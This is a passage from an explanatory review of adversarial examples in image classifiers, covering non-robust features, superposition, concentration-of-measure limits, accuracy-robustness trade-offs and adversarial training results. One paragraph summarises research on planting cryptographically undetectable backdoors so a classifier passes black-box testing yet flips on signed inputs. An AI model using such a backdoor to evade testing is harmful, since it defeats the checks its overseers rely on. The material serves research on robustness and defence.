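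Nakkiran also built a problem with no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ change of 0.9. A deep network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data. But for a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 could flip the prediction on almost every test image. This is the same kind of overfitting that Tanay and Griffin had shown in linear classifiers.

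Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They argued that fixing a network's bugs won't make it robust if it also relies on fragile features that are really in the data. They had never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, or that the dataset is the only cause.

The weakest part of Ilyas and colleagues' account is the formal definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because any robust feature can be turned into a non-robust one that matches it on real data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs one by adding a useless, fragile signal to a useful, robust one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but argue that their experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation. If networks relied on these mixtures, an attack could flip only the useless part, so a network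 trained on the shifted labels would fail on real photographs.

### Are the features real?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the features are useful beyond classification with labels. They trained networks on the rebuilt images from the first experiment, using three methods that need no labels: matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on original photographs.

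On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the methods, including ordinary training, was 0.791 for images rebuilt with a robust network and 0.307 for those rebuilt with a standard one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class and that a network learns to rely on.

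The test is somewhat unfair to non-robust features. An image rebuilt with a standard network still looks mostly like the random photograph it started from. A method that doesn't use the labels is unlikely to record the faint pattern rather than the visible scene, so a low score was to be expected. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features help a classifier, which Li and colleagues also find.

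Their second criticism is more serious. Ordinary networks trained on the "robust" images kept 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% in the original paper. But at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual size, networks trained with the least robust label-free method kept only 0.23%. Removing fragile features from the images therefore doesn't make every network trained on them robust.

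### What transfer says about causes

One adversarial image can fool several networks, which is odd because, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks, two hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that networks trained on similar photographs learn the same fragile patterns, so an attack that changes those patterns will affect them all. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that the same adversarial digits fooled networks trained on separate halves of the data.

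Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on five network designs. The designs that learned most from images altered to fool a ResNet-50 and then relabelled were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but Nakkiran's adversarial examples fit the same pattern, since they don't fool other networks and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images.

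But shared data can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well among networks of three different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. The training objective seems to determine which fragile patterns a network learns.

### Storing too many concepts

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks use "feature" in another sense. For them it is a concept that the network represents, such as "furry", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations $h$ are a sum of these directions $v_i$, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature. To read off feature $j$, a later layer takes the dot product with $v_j$. If the directions have length 1, this gives

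$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference, and it is zero if all the directions are perpendicular. But a layer of 20 units can have at most 20 perpendicular directions, so if it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as superposition. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one image, because the interference is then small and a threshold can remove most of it.

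Suppose the layer stores 100 features in its 20 units. Even if their directions are spread as evenly as possible, two directions typically overlap by about 0.2, positive or negative. Suppose also that the network subtracts a threshold of 0.5 from each reading and sets negative results to zero. If an image has no dog but has two other features at full strength, they add at most 0.4 to the "dog" reading, so the network does not detect a dog.

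Now suppose an attacker shifts each of the other 99 features by 0.05, up or down according to the sign of its overlap with "dog". Each shift adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the reading, so together they add 0.99, well over the threshold. Shifts with random signs would typically change the reading by only 0.1. A change of the same overall length to the dog feature alone would raise the reading by about 0.5, so the overlaps double the attack's effect. In a deep network, the attacker can do this again at every layer.

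### Turning superposition up and down

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on a toy network that squeezes 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to rebuild them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They controlled the superposition through the sparsity of the inputs, since training packs more features into the same units when few are present at once. To measure it, they estimated how many features the network represented per hidden unit. They trained 30 networks, with the share of non-zero inputs ranging from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each with a change one-tenth as long as an average input.

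The attack raised the error more in networks with more superposition. With an attack designed by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.99. The trend had one dip, where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could distort the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it.

They also ran the experiment in reverse and found that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per unit. In one comparison, the ordinary network had twice as much interference as the robust one. But many of the robust networks resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features must matter too. The toy network reconstructs its inputs rather than classifying them, which limits how much we can learn from it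 about classifiers.

### Evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis needed an indirect measure of superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a much larger learned set. Superposition should make this harder, because there are more features to capture and they overlap more. They fitted the autoencoders to versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, adversarially trained with budgets of different sizes. With the same number of directions allowed, the reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks.

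They also counted how many of these directions were active on each image. In the network's last stage, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images attacked with PGD, as one would expect if the attack works by slightly activating many features. The average for images attacked with the fast gradient sign method was only 128.

Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would lower the autoencoder's error. But the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that superposition might fall without being the cause of the fragility, because adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. The autoencoders also provide uncertain evidence. Shi and colleagues report that some autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

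The main gap, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, is that they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability is due to superposition. Nobody can yet directly control the amount of superposition in a real network, so its effect can't be isolated.

### A partial follow-up

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer by forcing classifiers to pass their information through a narrow layer just before the class scores. In small linear networks, they predicted the best attack from the directions of the classes, and PGD found nearly the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted attack is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which PGD would be expected to follow.

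Their result on transfer is more informative, because the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features came to be arranged more alike. Correlations in the training data shape this arrangement, which would explain why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers, including some without an added narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary. The linear classifiers that confused 3s with 7s support the claim that it isn't necessary, since they compute a single score and have no other feature for it to interfere with.

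### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. A network could learn fragile patterns from its data and also store them in overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered images in the experiment with wrong labels teach a new network useful things because the attack combines many useful features that interfere with each other, so we can't use that experiment to choose between the two accounts. Either account could also explain the high dimension of the perceptual manifolds that Salvatore and colleagues measured.

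The explanations that conflict most clearly are non-robust features and overfitting. Measurement B, which is fragile but helps tell cats from dogs, tilts the decision boundary as Tanay and Griffin describe, but it does so because it carries real information. More training data should straighten a boundary tilted by overfitting, but a network with unlimited data would still use B.

Measuring the overlap between features in a network trained on Ilyas and colleagues' "robust" images could help show whether adversarial examples come mainly from non-robust features or from superposition. If the network is harder to fool but its features overlap as much as those of a network trained on the original images, superposition is not the main cause. The reverse experiment would reduce the overlap throughout a large classifier without changing its training images. If the classifier remained as easy to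 fool, non-robust features would be the better explanation, but this experiment isn't yet possible because there is no known way to control superposition directly.

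## Is some vulnerability unavoidable, and what does robustness cost?

Most of the explanations so far attribute the weakness to the network, its training or its images, so a better classifier might avoid it. A group of theorems seems to rule this out for every possible classifier, but each theorem assumes something about how the images are spread through the cube.

### Concentration of measure

About half of all possible sequences of 10,000 coin tosses have more than 5,000 heads. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so about 99.7% of the other sequences have at least 4,850. Changing 151 tosses from tails to heads, about 1.5% of the total, is enough to bring these above 5,000.

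Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, a set that fills half the space lies very close to almost all the rest. On an ordinary three-dimensional ball, extending the northern half of the surface by a twentieth of the radius adds only another 2.5% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the same extension leaves out only 0.3% of the surface.

The northern half is also the worst case. A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality shows that any other set covering half the sphere, however ragged, has at least as much of the sphere within a given distance. Smaller sets follow a similar rule. If a set covers a share μ of a sphere with radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the share within a small distance ε of it is at least about

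$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\big),$$

where Φ is again the standard normal probability.

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) explains that researchers apply this to classifiers by taking the set to be the classifier's errors. An attacker can then turn any point within ε of the set into an error. In 3,072 dimensions, if errors cover 1% of the sphere, 99.9% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of an error.

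### Rare errors close to every point

The 2018 study by Gilmer and colleagues, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, examined adversarial examples in a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere a point is on. A small network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A version of PGD restricted to the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

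They then proved that for any classifier that labels a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10. To double the limit, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Even at 1 in 10 million, the limit is only 0.23, so the network's average distance of 0.18 was not far from the best possible. Networks of three different designs came similarly close to the limit.

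The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a group of results that derive adversarial examples from ordinary test error in this way. A perfect classifier for the two spheres only has to measure the distance from the centre. One of the three designs learned such a classifier from 50 million points. When trained on one million points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes.

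Gilmer and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that the limit carries over to real images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the images and lies an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. So a classifier of handwritten digits with that error rate doesn't have to be so fragile.

### Limits for perfect classifiers

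Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit that doesn't depend on the error rate. They assume that a generator produces the images by turning $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers into a picture. The generator must be smooth, so that a change of length 1 in those numbers changes the picture by at most $L$. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose predicted class changes under some alteration of size η or less is at least

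$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)} .$$

At η = 2$L$ this is 83%. An image's typical size, suitably scaled, is about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L = 1$, an attacker can therefore fool the classifier on most images by changing them by at most 20% of their size if $d$ is 100, and 2% if $d$ is 10,000.

The theorem applies to every change of prediction, even a correct one. A perfect classifier changes its answer only when the picture changes class, so for it the theorem would imply that a small alteration can turn most pictures of cats into pictures of something else. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes don't fool people, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large $d$.

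They also estimated the limit for CIFAR-10, using a trained generator with $d = 100$. For a quarter of the images, some change of at most 10% of the image's size must alter the prediction. A change of only 0.2% was enough for the network they had trained on attacked images, and about 0.02% for ordinary networks. Even if the assumption holds, the limit would allow a classifier fifty times more robust than the network trained on attacked images. The same method offers an explanation for transfer. Two classifiers that agree on nearly all images must share many of the small changes that alter their predictions, whatever their design.

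Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked directly with the cube of possible images and assumed no generator. Their result depends on $U$, the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The classifier either gets a random image of that class wrong or changes its answer within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

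$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon} .$$

If the class were spread evenly, so that $U = 1$, the formula would give 99.97% at ε = 1, a smaller change than the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. But evenly spread images are random noise. If every colour value in a class instead stays in the lower half of its range, $U$ is at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, close to the distance between two random images. The formula is right to give no guarantee below that, because a classifier could assign that whole corner of the cube to the class and be very robust.

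The choice of norm matters too. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative probability even for evenly spread images, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets in the cube really do grow that slowly in the ℓ∞ norm, so this isn't a flaw in their proof.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved that enlarging images of handwritten digits doesn't, by itself, lower the limit on how robust any classifier can be. Tanay and Griffin had already found that it doesn't make a linear classifier easier to fool. CIFAR-10 images and digits enlarged to 56 × 56 contain about the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136), yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely. They call the question in their title ill-posed,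 because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and the norm.

### What real images allow

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked which data permit a robust classifier. They concluded that if one exists, at least one class must have nearly all its images in a tiny part of the space. This is because an input is safe only if it lies more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and in many dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies near its surface. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume.

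That condition isn't enough by itself, since two classes could share the same tiny part. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if, except for a small share of the images, the classes occupy regions more than 2ε apart. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that classes are spread out, but it doesn't provide a way to find the classifier.

Researchers can estimate from real images how much vulnerability to adversarial examples the image distribution makes unavoidable. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for a set that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible within distance ε. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by using sets with a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10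 with ε = 8/255, the earlier search produced a set with about 6% of the images, which grew to 18.1% when images within ε were added. The improved search produced a set with 5.2%, which grew to only 6.3%.

Concentration of measure alone would therefore allow a classifier with about 5% error to have a robust accuracy of about 93.7%. The best CIFAR-10 network in a recent comparison, described below, reached 75.28%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main reason current image classifiers are vulnerable.

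Their calculation assumes that a classifier could confine its errors to the chosen set, but they don't show how to train one that does. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any realistic limit must also account for the labels, which the calculation ignores. The calculation shows that nothing in the distribution of CIFAR-10 images forces small errors to spread, but the true limit could still be well below 93.7%.

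### Networks with random weights

Other theorems concern the network instead of the data. They apply to networks with random weights, which is what networks usually have before training. For a single random linear score $w \cdot x$ in $d$ dimensions, the distance to the decision boundary is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$, which is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 3{,}072$ that is 1.8% of the image's length $\|x\|$. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that some deeper random networks are about as fragile, and later work removed their restrictions on layer width. All these results were for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

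Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, extended the result to convolutional networks with random weights. Rotating the input is equivalent to drawing a different first layer, so both predictions turn up often among the rotated inputs. Concentration of measure on the set of rotations then implies that some slight rotation changes the prediction. The theorem covers ReLU networks but gives no method for finding the adversarial example.

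In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied a method. They prove that, with a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step changes the prediction, and for most inputs its length is again of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. The argument combines three facts about a random network:

1. The score is probably small, at most some constant $a$.
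2. The gradient is probably not small, so its length is at least some constant $C$.
3. The gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$.

An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore changes the score by at least $(2a/C) \times (2C/3) = 4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the sign changes. A slightly longer argument replaces the continuous path with a single step. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and a fixed number of layers that don't widen too much from one to the next. Both convolutional theorems also rely on the input having many values at each position, but a colour photograph has only three.

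These theorems don't settle whether trained networks must be fragile, because training changes the quantities they depend on. A random network's score for a picture is small because its weights are unrelated to the picture. A trained linear classifier can align its weights with the difference between the classes, and the distance to the boundary may then be a large fraction of the image's length rather than a 55th of it. The theorems do show that networks start out fragile, so training has to remove the fragility. Daniely also cites proofs that some trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples, but networks in use have many more layers.

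### Accuracy against robustness

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may have to give up some clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the standard argument for this, using a constructed problem where robustness and accuracy conflict. Each example belongs to one of two classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Another 10,000 weak features are each normally distributed with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1.

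The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction changes the mean to $-0.03y$, which reduces the accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without this attack, because a change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of a feature whose magnitude is 1.

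No way of combining the features avoids the conflict. Consider a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature disagrees with the true class in 5% of cases, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of those wrong without exceeding its 1% error rate. It must therefore follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. After the attack, an ordinary input looks exactly like one of these cases, with the strong feature indicating one class and the weak features the other, so the classifier again follows the weak features, now wrongly, at least four-fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%, even with unlimited training data.

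The conflict between accuracy and robustness arises because an attacker can make inputs from one class indistinguishable from inputs of the other without exceeding her budget. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible for standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing each image by up to 8/255 could make them identical only if they differed by at most about 0.063, less than a third of that distance. Some function therefore classifies all these images correctly and robustly. Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods.

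This evidence is weaker than it looks, because samples from the artificial problem would pass the same test. Two inputs from opposite classes differ randomly in 10,000 weak features, and the largest of those differences is nearly always above 4. Even the closest of a billion such pairs would be dozens of times further apart than 0.12, which is twice the budget of 0.06. The artificial problem still forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because a classifier must also be right on new inputs. The measurement therefore shows that the collected photographs don't force a trade-off, but not that a classifier can avoid one on photographs in general.

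### The cost in published models

Whatever the cause, published robust models are plainly less accurate on clean inputs than standard ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of standard models. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The fourth column includes only robust models for which a standard model of exactly the same architecture has a published accuracy.

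| Images and budget | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to the best standard model | Gap to the same architecture (models compared) | Gap between the ten most robust models and the best standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.92 (41) | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 4.04 (9) | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 13.96 (10) | 21.21 |
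| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 (30) | 13.06 |

Comparing a robust model with the best standard model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because part of the gap comes from the standard model's better architecture. Comparing it with a standard model of the same architecture is fairer but still rough, since the two may have had different training data and settings. Only two of the robust models beat their matched standard model, both by about 0.4 points, and one of those two may have been matched to a related architecture rather than the same one.

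The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a smaller gap than the average robust model, so among robust models, more robustness isn't associated with lower clean accuracy. Better methods have evidently improved both. A system that combines a robust classifier with a standard one has the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.27 points.

The accuracy lost by making a model robust also depends on how many errors the standard model makes. The best standard CIFAR-10 model is 99.5% accurate, so it gets one unaltered image in 200 wrong. The ten most robust models average 93.65%, or about one error in 16 images.

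### Data, size and computation

A robust classifier may also need more training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for two classes that form normally distributed clusters in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). For example, suppose the centres of the two clusters have 10,000 coordinates, each +1 or −1 and opposite in the two classes, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. One training example, used directly as the weights of a linear classifier, gives a clean accuracy above 99.9%, because the noise in its 10,000 weights largely cancels out. But the noise helps an attacker who can move every coordinate by 0.25, because she can push each value against its weight, and accuracy falls to about half. Averaging four training examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to bring robust accuracy back above 99.9%.

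Schmidt and colleagues show that every learning method needs this extra data in their model, and that the factor can grow roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions, which would make it about 55 for 3,072 dimensions. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, stress that the factor is no larger than this. The result also depends on the distribution. In a second model, with two-valued inputs, Schmidt and colleagues found that applying a simple threshold to each input removes the need for extra data.

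Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness to the size of the model. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Apart from minor factors, its steepest slope is then at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 150 million. A model with 1.5 million parameters must have a slope of about 10 somewhere, and a smooth fit needs a hundred times as many parameters. The theorem assumes that the inputs show concentration of measure and that the labels are noisy. If photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions, the relevant $d$ is smaller and so is the required model. The bound doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise, and it doesn't guarantee that a large model is robust.

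The remaining obstacle is computing time. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for a broad set of problems where a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one if the search is allowed exponential time. They then construct a problem in which a simple linear classifier is easy to learn and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data can find the robust one. Many common methods learn this way. The problem is artificial, however, and nobody has shown that image recognition poses the same difficulty.

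*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show how little an outsider can learn by testing a model. A dishonest developer can add a hidden check to a classifier so that it changes its answer whenever the finest details of an input contain a valid digital signature. Anyone with the secret key can add such a signature to any input by changing it very slightly. If digital signatures are secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A classifier could therefore pass every black-box test of robustness and still have an adversarial example next to every input. Someone who can read the code can see this backdoor. The paper also describes one that stays hidden even from a person with all the weights, but only for a restricted type of learning and under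 stronger assumptions.

### Human vision

Bubeck and colleagues cite human vision as evidence that an accurate classifier need not be fragile. Pal and colleagues make the same argument, while granting that human robustness is imperfect. Neither group measures human robustness, and experiments suggest that people are more sensitive to adversarial changes than one might expect.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered images to fool several networks at once, after adding to the networks a stage that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of view. Participants saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, then chose between two classes. The changes made them more likely to choose the class the attack aimed for. The same changes turned upside down had much less effect, so the added noise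 alone doesn't explain the errors. But the changes were larger than the usual 8 steps out of 255, and people with time to look could still recognise the objects.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed participants two altered copies of the same picture, such as a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps. The effect was small, and participants were only comparing two pictures. A person who finds one vase slightly more cat-like still calls it a vase, whereas a network may confidently call the altered copy a cat.

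*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found much larger effects. Image changes computed with standard networks hardly affected what people said they saw, but changes of the same ℓ2 length computed with adversarially trained networks often changed the category people reported, nearly as reliably as they changed the networks' own classifications. These changes were considerably larger than most robustness tests allow, and they tended to add visible traces of the new category.

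All three experiments use transfer attacks on people, because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. Transfer attacks made several failed defences look far more robust than they were, and the third experiment shows that attacks built on a better substitute model reveal weaknesses in people that attacks built on a worse one miss. Human robustness at 8/255 is therefore an upper estimate, like any robust accuracy measured with weak attacks. But people recognise altered CIFAR-10 images that undefended networks always misclassify, and no experiment has come close to making a person fail that completely.

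## How does robustness training work, and how far has it come?

Adversarial training has lasted longer than any other defence. During training, an attack alters the images, and the network learns to give them their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, adversarial training has raised robust accuracy from 0% to nearly 74%. Much of the later gain came from more data and computation.

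### The training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to lower the average loss on the training images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each image with the worst version of it that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

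The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used for CIFAR-10, the loop is:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
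2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image, with a random start and ten steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then go back to step 1.

Each batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed since the last one. Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attack has found the true worst case, because the gradient of the worst-case loss is then the gradient of the loss at that image. But PGD can miss the worst case, so this training doesn't prove that the finished network is robust.

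Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images because it steers the network away from fragile features, such as measurement B in the earlier example of cats and dogs, even when those features are the most accurate on such images.

### TRADES and the cost of a training step

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced a popular variant, TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. For each image, it minimises

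$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p$ is the network's list of softmax confidences. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they move apart. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second rewards giving the altered image the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is right. A larger β puts more weight on consistency, which usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy.

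The best value of β in TRADES depends on the network. In the 2025 paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, and clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy barely changed and was highest at β = 3. TRADES also needs careful testing, because Talluri reports that it can mask gradients at some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate.

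A training step in TRADES takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count. They measure computation in forward passes, each a single run of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for computing the gradients. In TRADES, each of the ten PGD steps takes two units, because it needs a gradient only for the image, not for the weights. Running the clean image takes one more, and computing the loss on both images and its gradient takes six, for a total of 27.

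### Overfitting and generated images

Ordinary networks can often keep training long after they fit every training image, with little loss of test accuracy. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images typically peaks and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) studied this robust overfitting and found that stopping near the peak made plain adversarial training about as good as most proposed refinements. On RobustBench, their network has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network, although their network is larger.

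Stopping training early limits the damage, but adding data helps much more. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem suggested that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy does. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers now add millions of images made by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while training a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small patches. They measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD.

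| Share of generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Training lasted for the equivalent of 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10. A network given only the real photographs trained on each one 1,000 times, while a network given a pool of 50 million generated images trained on a typical one about once and so had little chance to memorise it. Wu and colleagues didn't stop training early, so the result in the first row probably reflects some robust overfitting.

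Generated images most likely help because they add variety, which forces the network to learn patterns that hold across many similar images. The diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the network, so it can't supply outside facts about cats.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table traces the leaderboard's figures at 8/255. (The TRADES team used a very slightly smaller budget, 0.031.)

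| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images, no extra photographs | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
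| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

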